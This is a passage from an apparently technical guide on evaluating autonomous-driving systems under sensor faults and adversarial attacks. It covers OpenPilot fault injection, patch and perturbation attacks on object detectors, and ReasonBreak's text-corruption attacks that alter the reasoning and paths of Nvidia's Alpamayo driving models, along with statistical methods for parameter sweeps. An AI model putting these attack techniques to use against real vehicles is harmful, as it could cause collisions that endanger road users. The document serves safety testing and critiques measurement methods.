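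|---|---|---|---|
| None (300 runs) | 4.6% | 19% | 51.6% |
| Smallest, about 20–25 cm (100 runs) | 24% | 34% | 24% |
| Middle (100 runs) | 5% | 81% | 2% |
| Largest, about 1 m (100 runs) | 13% | 74% | 0% |

With the smallest error, the car often kept going, and its average steering angle rose from 3.8° to 9.0°. With larger errors, it usually got stuck in the passing lane, which was the lane for oncoming traffic. The middle error led to few collisions, but the simulation contained no oncoming cars, so Roberts and colleagues did not measure how dangerous it is to stop in that lane.

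### Emergency braking and the driver in the OpenPilot tests

Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot in closed loop with MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios, including one in which the car ahead suddenly stopped and one in which another car cut in. They injected three types of fault: the stepped distance error, a 3% error in the curvature of the intended path, and both together. They ran each type ten times in every scenario from each of two starting distances, for 120 runs per type and 360 in total.

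Without any safety intervention, all 360 attack runs ended in an accident, either a collision with a car ahead or alongside or a departure from the lane. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 fault-free runs, ten of them in the scenario where the car ahead suddenly stops. Because half of the fault-free runs in that scenario failed, its results are weaker evidence of the attack's effect than those from the other five scenarios.

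The researchers then added a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, limits on the commands that OpenPilot can send, and automatic emergency braking. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Intervention | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking on corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
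| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking on corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

One entry is doubtful. For distance errors when only the driver could intervene, the paper lists accidents in 52% of runs, which would mean the driver prevented accidents in 48% of runs rather than 40%.

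Emergency braking on corrupted data mostly failed because it never activated. It activated in 19.17% of the distance runs and prevented an accident in the same share. The brake compares the time to collision with a threshold, which is the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. Suppose the car is closing at 4 m/s on another car travelling at 30 mph, which makes the threshold about 4.6 seconds. At the moment of impact, the corrupted distance is still 38 metres, which gives a time to collision of 9.5 seconds, so the brake never activates. With the true distance, it activates when the cars are about 18 metres apart.

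The 100% result also depends on how cautiously the researchers set the brake. At 50 mph, behind a car doing 30 mph, the system starts braking when the true gap is about 53 metres. A system that brakes later to avoid false alarms might prevent fewer accidents, even with an independent sensor.

OpenPilot itself can make the error worse. Within about two metres of the car ahead, it no longer recognises that car and accelerates into it. Emergency braking prevented some lane departures, although it was not designed to, because the car accelerated towards the one ahead and the brake stopped it before it left the lane.

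When both errors were present, the driver alone prevented a larger share of accidents than the driver combined with the other systems. The share fell from 69.17% to 38.33% when only the command limits were added, then rose to at least 50% when emergency braking was added too. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower share to the emergency brake, which has the highest priority and overrides the driver, but these figures do not support that explanation. Something about the command limits, or another difference between the runs, must account for the drop.

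The researchers also tested a neural network that received uncorrupted sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Under distance errors, it cut forward collisions from 82.50% of runs to 1.67%, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside rose from 17.50% to 65.83%. Counting only forward collisions would have made the network look almost completely successful.

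They then varied the driver's reaction time, with all other interventions switched off:

| Reaction time | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

Drivers who reacted faster generally prevented more accidents, with some small reversals. Each percentage comes from 120 runs and has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so those reversals mean little. The largest change was for curvature errors, where increasing the reaction time from 1 to 1.5 seconds lowered the share of accidents prevented by more than 20 points. The car can leave its lane very quickly, so a tester who assumes a one-second reaction time will get a much better result from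 the same software than one who assumes 1.5 seconds.

Road friction had little effect on accident prevention until the road became very slippery. The researchers tested this with driver intervention, command limits and emergency braking all enabled, with the braking system using corrupted data. At half the normal friction, the interventions prevented 47.50% of accidents from distance errors and 45.83% from curvature errors, close to the results at normal friction. At a quarter of normal friction, the figures fell to 43.33% and 18.33%.

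### Six false perceptions at one crossing

Nascimento and colleagues tested a car that had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars. A simplified controller predicted when the crossing would be free and adjusted the car's speed to reach it in time. They ran 8,695 golden runs and 9,661 with injection, and compared the odds of a collision, which are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none:

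| False perception | Odds of a collision relative to golden runs |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Non-existent car | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Distances too long or too short | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The ranking depends on the layout of this crossing. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times those in the golden runs, but none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. A 0.29-second delay also had no significant effect, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds.

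Which car the error affected mattered just as much. Hiding or falsifying the first car in the crossing traffic raised the odds to 6.09 times the golden odds, while doing the same to the third car lowered them to 0.24 times. A detection score that counts missed and false objects would treat these errors alike.

The odds in the table understate the effect of an active fault. The software made one random draw at the start of each permanent run, which activated the hallucination with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The campaign used these five settings equally often, so about 82% of the "permanent" runs contained no hallucination. The published regression implies collisions in about 1.3% of golden runs and 4.8% of permanent runs. If the inactive runs crashed as often as the golden runs, about 20% of the active runs must have ended in a collision.

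The results for minimum distance are harder to explain. On average, the car came within 8.62 metres of the nearest crossing car in golden runs, and 1.73 metres closer in permanent runs. But if only 18.2% of those permanent runs had an active hallucination, the average could have fallen by at most 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres, even if the minimum distance had been zero in every active run. If the software worked as described, something besides the hallucinations must have differed between the two groups. A tester can check for this by comparing the golden runs with runs that had injection switched on but no fault activated.

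### Detection precision and driving safety

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues asked whether the attacks that damage detection most are also the most dangerous. They attacked two object detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, on 600 recorded scenes. A planner then used the detected objects to find a path to a point 15 metres away, and they checked whether this path led to a collision.

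They measured detection by average precision, which rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. A small perturbation of the whole image reduced DSGN's average precision on the easiest category of objects from 70.94% to almost zero. For lane changes to the right, however, the share of scenes with a collision-free path fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%.

A patch had the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN. Placed in the part of the image towards which the car was heading, it lowered average precision only from 56.47% to 47.82%, but reduced the share of scenes with a collision-free path from 95.3% to 54.7%. The patch created few false objects, but they often blocked the road. Nearly all of the many false objects created by perturbing the whole image were beside the road, where they hardly affected the path.

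Zhang and colleagues suspected that the complex textures beside the road made false objects easier to create there. When they replaced those textures with road surface in example scenes, the false objects disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that precision and safety are decoupled, but their choice of measures exaggerates the separation. Most of the harm from the patch came from scenes in which the planner found no path. Among the paths it found, collisions rose only from 1.1% to 4.7%. A real car without a path might brake safely or stop somewhere dangerous, and recorded scenes cannot show which. In the right-lane changes, DSGN's collision rate doubled from 1.7% to 3.6% under the perturbation they describe as having little effect. The short planning distance also hides some errors, since a car that the detector misses 40 metres away cannot cause a collision within the first 15 metres.

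Attacks on stop signs show a similar gap between detection and driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested earlier attacks that hide stop signs from a detector on a complete driving pipeline. None made the car break a traffic rule. When they redesigned the attack to account for the car's motion and the sign's changing size in the image, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

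### What a perception score can replace

Perception tests on recorded images can measure how often a disturbance causes an error, how large the error is, and how long it lasts. The tester can use these measurements to estimate the first factor in the equation for the patch without a driving simulator, provided the images cover the distances and angles of a real approach. The tester can then inject errors of that size and duration at the output and measure how often they lead to a collision.

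A perception score can also replace a driving test for a simple manoeuvre if it includes the distance at which the car must detect the object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, do this for a car approaching a stop sign. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s · r/3.6 + s²/(250 · f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detector that reliably finds the sign only from 40 metres away passes on the dry road and fails on the wet one, although its average precision on the same images has not changed.

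The test is conservative, because a car that detects the sign too late for a comfortable stop might still manage an emergency stop. It works because there is only one relevant object and one correct response. But at the crossing Nascimento and colleagues simulated, the same delay could be harmless or fatal depending on which gap the car chose.

In a modular car, a perception test may be enough to show that an attack would not cause a collision. If the attack changes nothing that perception sends to the planner, and the planner gets no other information from the image, the car will drive as it would have without the attack. Unchanged average precision doesn't show this, because it could stay the same even if perception missed one pedestrian. For an end-to-end network, the tester would have to compare the planned trajectories instead.

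Perception scores cannot replace a closed-loop test for measuring collision rates, near misses, cars that get stuck, or the benefit of an emergency brake or an alert driver. They are also a poor basis for choosing the safer of two detectors. In the patch test on Stereo R-CNN, moving the patch from random positions to the side the car was turning towards raised the share of safe left-lane changes from 68.9% to 81.9%, even though average precision on easy objects fell from 53.17% to 48.14%.

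## Running a parameter sweep and separating its effect from chance

A parameter sweep repeats a driving test at several values of a setting, such as the size or duration of a distance error, to measure how that setting affects the collision rate. But the rate also varies between batches of runs with identical settings. A tester who ignores this variation may mistake it for an effect of the setting or miss a real effect.

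Testers usually decide on the question, choose the ranges, make golden runs, and repeat them with different random seeds before running the sweep. They then fit a curve to the results, add runs where the curve is steepest, and report every rate with an interval.

### Fixing the question and the range

A sweep needs a question that specifies the outcome, the setting and the manoeuvre, such as "At what noise level do more than 5% of overtaking runs end in a safety violation?" A question like "Is the car sensitive to sensor noise?" is too vague. The tester should write the question down before seeing any results, because with ten unrelated outcomes to choose from and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

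Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of autonomous driving software to low-level sensor cyber attacks*, simulated electromagnetic interference with a steering-angle sensor. They connected a model of the sensor to the driving software of a real vehicle and ran the combination in CARLA. The interference lasted for 10 metres of driving, or for 20 metres in a second set of straight-road runs. The table shows the share of runs with a safety violation, such as mounting the pavement, coming within half a metre of another vehicle, or losing track of the car's own position:

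| Noise level | Straight road, 10 m | Straight road, 20 m | Overtaking, 10 m | Left turn, 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 34% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 36% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% | 39% | 28% |

On the straight road, violations begin between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.05. In the other two manoeuvres, they are already common at 0.01, the lowest level tested, so finding the highest safe level would require another sweep below it. When the right scale is unknown, it helps to space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

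A parameter range can also extend too far. Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022), in *ComFASE*, delayed radio messages in a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely and share their speed and acceleration by radio. They attacked the second of four vehicles with every combination of 25 start times, 15 delays from 0.2 to 3 seconds, and 30 attack durations from 1 to 30 seconds. The 11,250 runs took about seven hours on one computer, and 5,923 ended in a collision.

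Extending the attack beyond four seconds barely changed the number of collisions, yet 26 of the 30 durations were longer than that. Durations from 0.2 to 4 seconds in steps of 0.2, plus one long attack, would have needed only 7,875 runs and shown much more clearly where the effect begins. The overall collision share of 52.6% also depends on this choice of values, so it is not a failure rate.

### Why identical runs differ

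A simulator can produce different results from the same settings even when the tester fixes the random seed. Parallel calculations can finish in a different order, which changes how numbers are rounded. If the driving software isn't synchronized with the simulator, it may also process fewer camera frames when the computer is busy. As a result, the car may brake slightly earlier or later.

These differences matter most in close calls. Suppose a car stops on average 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the stopping point is normally distributed, the car hits the pedestrian in about 5% of golden runs. A disturbance that adds 0.4 metres to the stopping distance raises this to about 37%. If the car stops 3 metres short on average, the same disturbance causes practically no collisions.

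Repeating a run with the same seed measures the simulator's own variation, while changing the seed or the scene also shows how much the traffic matters. Testers need some runs of both kinds, but new scenes usually add more information. If a car always collides in half of all possible scenes and never in the other half, one run in each of 120 scenes gives a collision rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With 30 runs in each of four scenes, as in each condition of the CARLA attack campaign by Piazzesi and colleagues, the standard error would be 25 points, because the 29 repeats of each scene would add no information.

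Pairing each disturbed run with a golden run of the same scene removes much of the variation between scenes. In this invented example, a tester runs 200 scenes both ways:

| | Safe with the disturbance | Collision with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe golden run | 172 | 14 |
| Collision in the golden run | 4 | 10 |

The collision rate rises from 7% to 12%. Only the 18 scenes with different outcomes contribute to the change. If b scenes became worse, c became better and n is the total, then

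change = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

This gives a rise of 5 points with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1. If the tester had used 200 separate scenes for each condition and found the same rates, the interval would run from −0.7 to 10.7, which includes zero. Pairing helps less if the simulator varies so much that the two runs of a pair have little in common.

In the four scenes where the disturbance seemed to prevent a collision, it may have made the car slow down, or the golden runs may have crashed by chance. A second set of golden runs can help decide between these explanations. If about four scenes improve and about four get worse between the two golden sets, chance is enough to explain the four apparent improvements.

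### Excess deviation in ReasonBreak

Collisions can be too rare for a small test, so some testers measure how far the car strays from a reference path, but cars stray even without an attack.

The attacks in *ReasonBreak* corrupt the text input of Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two Nvidia models that produce written reasoning along with a driving path. In the closed-loop tests, the software scrambled words, changed capital letters or added wrong characters at random each time it called the model. For each time step t, the evaluation calculates the excess deviation:

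Δₜ = d(attacked positionₜ, reference positionₜ) − d(clean positionₜ, reference positionₜ).

Here d is the distance between two positions, and the clean position comes from a run without corrupted text. If the attacked car is 1.4 metres from the reference and the clean car is 1 metre from it, the excess is 0.4 metres.

The threshold for the average excess over a stretch of the drive has a large effect on the success rate in the 50 recorded scenes:

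| Threshold | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1.0 m | 58% | 34% |
| 1.5 m | 50% | 30% |
| 2.0 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3.0 m | 32% | 20% |

Alpamayo1.5 does better at every threshold, but its lead falls from 24 points to 12 as the threshold changes.

Subtracting a clean run corrects for drift that occurs in every run, but it cannot remove random drift. Suppose the car's distance from the reference varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 metres, close to the default threshold of 0.5 metres. Subtracting the average of ten clean runs instead would reduce the standard deviation to 0.31 metres.

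Counting a success whenever any stretch of a run exceeds the threshold also gives chance many opportunities to produce one. *ReasonBreak* requires the excess to persist, to exclude brief noise. Extending this requirement from one step to eleven lowered the success rate on Alpamayo1 only from 76% to 68%. This rules out momentary spikes as the main explanation, but a car that drifts by chance can also stay off course for many steps. *ReasonBreak* does not compare two sets of clean runs, which would show how often chance alone produces a success. If one clean set met the success criterion against the other in 20% of scenes, chance could account for a large part of the 48% success rate on Alpamayo1.5.

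Excess deviation can also miss a real change. If a car is 1 metre left of the reference in the clean run and 1 metre right of it under attack, it has moved by 2 metres, but its excess deviation is zero. Also recording the distance between the car's positions in the two runs would reveal this change.

The exact success rule also affects the measured success rate. The formula in *ReasonBreak* averages the excess over a stretch of steps, but its threshold comparison requires every step to exceed the threshold. Excesses of 0, 0, 0 and 2.4 metres average 0.6 metres, so they pass the 0.5-metre threshold under the formula but fail the stricter rule. The paper's main results give success rates of 48% to 62% for changing Alpamayo1's reasoning, while its appendix gives 78% to 90% for the default persistence of four steps. The main results are closer to the appendix figures for eleven steps, so the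 two sets may come from different rules.

### Fitting a response curve and refining it

In the earlier braking example, the car collides if it overestimates the gap ahead by more than 18.6 metres. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, the collision rate would jump from 0 to 100% at that error. If the threshold varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the jump becomes an S-shaped curve:

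p(x) = Φ((x − m)/s).

Here x is the error, m is the error at which half the runs end in a collision, and s is the standard deviation of the threshold. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

Suppose a tester first tries errors of 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres. The expected collision rates are 0%, 0%, 92% and 100%, and curves with very different values of m and s would fit them. Another 100 runs each at 16, 17, 18 and 19 metres would produce about 1, 5, 27 and 66 collisions, enough to estimate m to within about 0.2 metres. The same 400 runs at 0, 5, 25 and 30 metres would hardly improve the estimate.

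Real curves often need two more parameters, because golden runs sometimes fail and strong disturbances do not always cause a failure:

p(x) = g + (h − g) · Φ((x − m)/s),

where g is the failure rate in golden runs and h is the level at which the curve flattens. In the overtaking runs with steering noise, g is about 1% and h about 40%. A curve forced to reach 100% would put the middle of the rise in the wrong place. An S-shaped curve is unsuitable when the effect reverses, as it did in the 2023 overtaking tests with a false car position.

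A flat curve may also reflect an unfinished search, as in DERAIL's budget sweep.

Some studies report a correlation instead of a curve, which can be misleading because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steeply the line rises. For unfinished trips on the straight road, Roberts and colleagues found a correlation with noise of 0.99 for 10 metres of interference and 0.84 for 20 metres, and they suggest that the longer attack is somewhat less sensitive to noise. However, a line fitted to the same results rises by about 15 percentage points per 0.1 of noise for the shorter attack and 21 for the longer one. The longer attack has the lower correlation because its failure rate rises early and then levels off.

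### When two settings act together

Suppose a car crashes only if a perception error is both large and late. A small error is harmless at any time, and after an early one the car can recover. A tester starts with a small, early error and changes one setting at a time:

| Error | Moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Early | Safe |
| Large | Early | Safe |
| Small | Late | Safe |
| Large | Late | Collision |

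The tester runs only the first three combinations and concludes that neither setting matters.

Sobol indices avoid this mistake by varying all the settings together. They divide the variance of the outcome among the settings and their interactions. The first-order index of a setting A is

S_A = Var(E[Y | A])/Var(Y),

where Y is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. E[Y | A] is the average outcome at a given value of A, taken over all the other settings.

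If large errors and late moments each have a probability of one half and occur independently, a quarter of the runs end in a collision. The variance of Y is therefore 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Half of the runs with a large error end in a collision, and none of the runs with a small error do. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index of error size is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. By symmetry, the index of the moment is also 1/3. The interaction between error size and moment accounts for the remaining 1/3 of the variance.

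Sobol indices depend on how often each value of a setting occurs. If only 10% of errors are late, the index for error size falls to 0.05, and the indices for timing and for the interaction between size and timing are 0.47 each, even though the car has not changed. A tester who reports Sobol indices must therefore state the distribution of every setting, as with coverage.

Simulator variability also contributes to the variance in results. Suppose large, late errors cause a collision in only 80% of runs, and each setting is again evenly split. Error size, moment and their interaction then each explain a quarter of the variance, and the last quarter is due to chance. A tester can separate chance from the interaction only by repeating some combinations of settings.

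*ReasonBreak* varies the strength of the text corruption and the length of the input separately in its open-loop tests. With the input fixed at 29 tokens (short pieces of text), increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo1's path from 24.8% to 39.2%. With the strength fixed at 0.4, lengthening the input from 12 to 51 tokens raised the success rate from 15.4% to 53.0%. Because these sweeps don't vary both settings together, they can't show whether corruption is especially harmful in long inputs.

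ComFASE's full grid can reveal interactions between attack settings, but averaging the results over the grid hides them. The platoon accelerated and braked in five-second cycles. Most attacks that began before 17.2 seconds or after 20.6 seconds caused a collision, while many that began between 19.4 and 20.2 seconds did not. Yet most of the attacks lasted at least five seconds, so they covered a whole cycle whenever they began.

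A plausible explanation is that the beginning of the attack is the dangerous part. When the delay starts, the vehicle relies on old information until the first delayed message arrives. After that, messages arrive regularly again, although late. This would also explain why longer attacks did little extra damage. Plotting collisions against start time separately for short and long delays would test this explanation. Malik and colleagues instead plotted the results against start time, delay and duration one at a time, averaging over the other two.

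Detecting an interaction between two settings takes more runs than detecting the effect of one. In the steering-noise study, doubling the length of the interference raised the violation rate by 24 points at a noise level of 0.05 but by only 12 points at 0.2. All the percentages for the straight road are even numbers, which suggests 50 runs per condition, although the described design has 100. With 50 runs per condition, the 12-point difference between those increases has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it is unclear whether the length of the interference matters more at the lower noise level.

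### What each way of choosing runs can estimate

A grid becomes expensive as settings are added. Five settings with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, even without repeats. Testers can choose a smaller set of runs in several ways, but some of them do not produce a failure rate:

| Method | How it chooses runs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Every combination of chosen values | Response curves and interactions at those values |
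| Random sampling | Draws from a stated distribution | The average failure rate under that distribution |
| Screening | Changes one setting at a time from many random starting points | Which settings matter and which can stay fixed |
| Fuzzing | Alters earlier inputs, often those that came closest to failure | Examples of failures, but not how common they are |
| Learned search | Uses a model of earlier results to predict where failures are likely | The boundary between safe and unsafe settings, if the model is accurate there |

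Screening would detect the interaction in the table of large and late errors, because some of its starting points would already have a late moment or a large error. Screening five settings from 20 starting points takes 120 runs. The tester can then build a grid from the two or three settings that matter. Estimating Sobol indices usually takes thousands of runs, but the tester can reduce that number by fixing the unimportant settings first.

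*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzing to look for dangerous sensor faults in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. The paper's tool, FADE, models 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. It first runs each of 100 traffic scenarios without a fault and continues only if the car drives safely. It then tries several versions of a fault, such as different amounts of rain on the lens. A genetic algorithm keeps the versions that most reduce the time to collision or move the car furthest from its fault-free path, then combines and alters them to make new ones.

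A fault counts as dangerous in a scenario if more than five of its versions cause a safety violation. Violations include collisions, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to arrive. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times with different scenario details. They reported an average of 34.2 violations for a broken camera lens, 28.1 for overexposure and 0.6 for a camera knocked out of alignment. The lidar faults ranged from 51 violations for noise from faulty circuits to 95 for a tilted sensor.

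The search could choose the most harmful tilt within its range, so the count of 95 does not mean that a tilted lidar causes a violation in 95% of drives. A wider range could produce a higher count. The contrast between lidar and camera misalignment also depends on the ranges. Results from a 2° range and a 20° range are not comparable even if the search explores both thoroughly, as Tian and colleagues argue theirs does.

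For overexposure, the ten repetitions produced between 22 and 34 violations. If each repetition were a random sample of 100 scenarios with a 28% chance of a violation, the standard deviation would be 4.5. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten counts would be about 14. The observed gap was 12, which is what sampling variation would produce. A single repetition could have made overexposure look more harmful than a broken lens, or less harmful than blur, which averaged 25 violations.

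FADE's rule of more than five violations also helps avoid mistaking chance failures for effects of the fault. Suppose the car fails in 5% of runs of a scenario even without a fault, and the search tries 40 versions of a harmless fault. The chance that at least one run fails is 87%, but the chance that more than five fail is only 1.4%. If the car fails in 20% of runs without a fault, the chance of more than five failures rises to 84%. Such a scenario would still pass a single fault-free (golden) run four times out of five, so borderline scenarios need repeated golden runs.

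Tian and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with a random choice of the same number of fault versions, which found fewer violations. In physical tests, they reproduced on average 60% of the selected violations from a covered lens and 92% of those from strong light. They call these figures failure rates, but because they selected only cases that had already failed in simulation, the figures measure how often simulated failures recur on a real car.

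A tester can correct for a search that favours dangerous settings if the probability of choosing each setting is known. Each result then receives the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often setting x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the test chose it:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose large errors make up 10% of real errors but 80% of those tested. In 1,000 runs, 400 of the 800 large errors and 2 of the 200 small ones cause a collision. The raw collision rate is 40.2%, but the weighted rate is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%.

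This correction does not work if the search never tries some settings that occur in use. It is also hard to apply to a genetic algorithm, because each generation depends on the previous results and nobody knows the overall q(x). The tester can instead use the search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate their frequency.

### Signs of a bad sweep

If every run fails, the sweep has gone past the point where the setting affects whether a run fails. ComFASE included 25 runs that blocked all messages to and from the second vehicle, and all 25 ended in a collision, so the collision count can't be used to compare start times. The vehicle that caused the crash still varied. It was the second in the platoon in 48% of runs, the third in 40% and the fourth in 12%. Impact speed can help in the same way. If no run fails, the tester should check that the disturbance took effect and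 extend the range, because a failure rate of about 6% could still produce 50 runs without a failure.

When a curve rises and falls without a clear reason, the test often had too few repeats. In the left-turn tests with steering noise, violations fell from 32% to 28% when the noise doubled, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. Averages can be even less stable. At the highest noise level, the summed distance from the planned path averaged 77.9 metres with a standard deviation of 154.9 metres, so a few runs with very large deviations must dominate the average. The median and the share of runs above a stated distance would together be a better summary.

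The baseline can also change during a campaign. If a tester finishes all the golden runs and then updates the simulator or starts more jobs on the same computer, the disturbed runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. Running all the conditions in random order, with golden runs spread throughout, prevents such changes from affecting only one condition. It also lets the tester compare early golden runs with late ones.

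A steady baseline may still be too poor to use. In *ReasonBreak*, Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some attacks made it do so less often. Where the baseline often fails, the tester should report how many safe drives became unsafe and how many unsafe drives became safe, because the two can cancel out in the total.

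## Random noise and optimised changes of the same size

Testing a driving system at a range of noise levels reveals little about how it would handle an attack that changes the pixels by the same amount. Random changes mostly cancel out inside the network, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up. In the DERAIL tests, for example, optimised patches caused more collisions than random ones.

### Why small changes add up

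The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each of the d values in an image by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If value i changes by δᵢ, the score changes by

Σ wᵢδᵢ.

Suppose every weight has the same size a, some positive and some negative, and each value changes by ε. An attacker who knows the signs raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change then adds εa to the score, so changing d values adds εad in total.

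Random noise raises or lowers each value with equal probability, so the average change in the score is zero. The variances add up to d · ε²a², which gives a standard deviation of εa√d. The attack therefore moves the score

εad/(εa√d) = √d

times as far as typical noise does.

The 384 × 160 colour image in the CARLA campaign has 184,320 values, so the factor is about 429. If the attack moves the score by 10 points, noise of the same size typically moves it by 0.023. Even the most harmful of a million noise patterns would move the score by only about five standard deviations, or about 1% of the attack's effect.

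The factor is Σ|wᵢ|/√(Σwᵢ²), which is largest when all the weights are equal in size. It is about 343 if the weights follow a normal distribution, and 43 if only 1% of the values affect the score, all equally.

Errors can also cancel out over time. Suppose each frame's error pushes the car slightly sideways and the car does not correct itself. Twenty errors in the same direction push it 20 times as far as one error, but 20 independent errors typically push it only about √20, or 4.5, times as far. A tester should therefore report whether the noise changed with every frame or stayed the same throughout the run.

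### Curved boundaries and partial control

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the calculation to classifiers with curved decision boundaries, such as neural networks. A decision boundary is a surface in the space of possible images where the predicted class changes. If the nearest boundary is at Euclidean distance r, a change in a random direction needs a length of roughly r√d to cross it, provided the boundary is flat enough.

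They also consider an attacker with partial control, who can mix m randomly drawn patterns in any proportion but cannot set each pixel separately. This attacker needs a change of length

r√(d/m).

For a flat boundary, the most damaging direction lies mostly outside the range of the m patterns. On average, m/d of its squared length lies within that range, so the attacker has to push √(d/m) times as far.

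| Patterns the attacker can mix (m) | Length needed, relative to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 (random noise) | about 429 |
| 10 | about 136 |
| 1,843 (1% of d) | 10 |
| 184,320 (full control) | 1 |

The table applies the formula to the camera image, which has 184,320 values. An attacker with 1% of the possible control needs a change only ten times as long as the best possible change, which may still be too small for a person to notice.

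Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four pairings of network and image dataset, with m between d/100 and d/4. The length needed was on average no more than 10% above the prediction. These measurements exclude purely random noise, for which the theory requires the flattest boundaries and individual results vary most. A driving system also has braking thresholds and plausibility checks that can make its response change abruptly, so the factor of 429 roughly indicates the scale of the difference but cannot be used to convert collision counts.

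### What errors under noise reveal about attacks

Noise tests are still useful if they produce some errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the following relation, which is exact for a linear model:

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to each value, and μ is the share of noisy images that the model gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier for response curves.

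If the model gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image. Ford and colleagues use small images with 3,072 values each as an example. Typical noise in these images has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. In the 184,320-value camera image, typical noise would have a length of 43, and the nearest error would be 185 times closer at the same 1% error rate.

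Ford and colleagues tested this relation on several neural networks and found that it approximately held for most images. But a noise test for one kind of error can miss a closer error. For a picture of a panda, a network classified 0.1% of noisy versions at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle", which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at a particular wrong class found one at 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

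A noise test that finds no errors provides much weaker evidence about optimised changes. If a model makes no errors on a million noisy images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about three in a million. For a linear model and noise with σ = 0.1, that bound means the nearest error is at least 0.45 away from the original image. A change of that size, spread evenly over the whole camera image, alters each value by about 0.001, or a quarter of one brightness level. The default DERAIL attack can change each value by up to eight levels, about 30 times as much.

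Noise can also help check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had blocked gradient-based searches without making the network more robust. None of them improved the network's performance under noise. If attacks fail but errors under noise stay the same, a tester should suspect that the search is missing errors that are still there. One exception was a network for handwritten digits, which became more robust to small optimised changes without improving under noise.

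Good results under Gaussian noise do not carry over to every natural disturbance either. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and compared its accuracy with that of an ordinary version:

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

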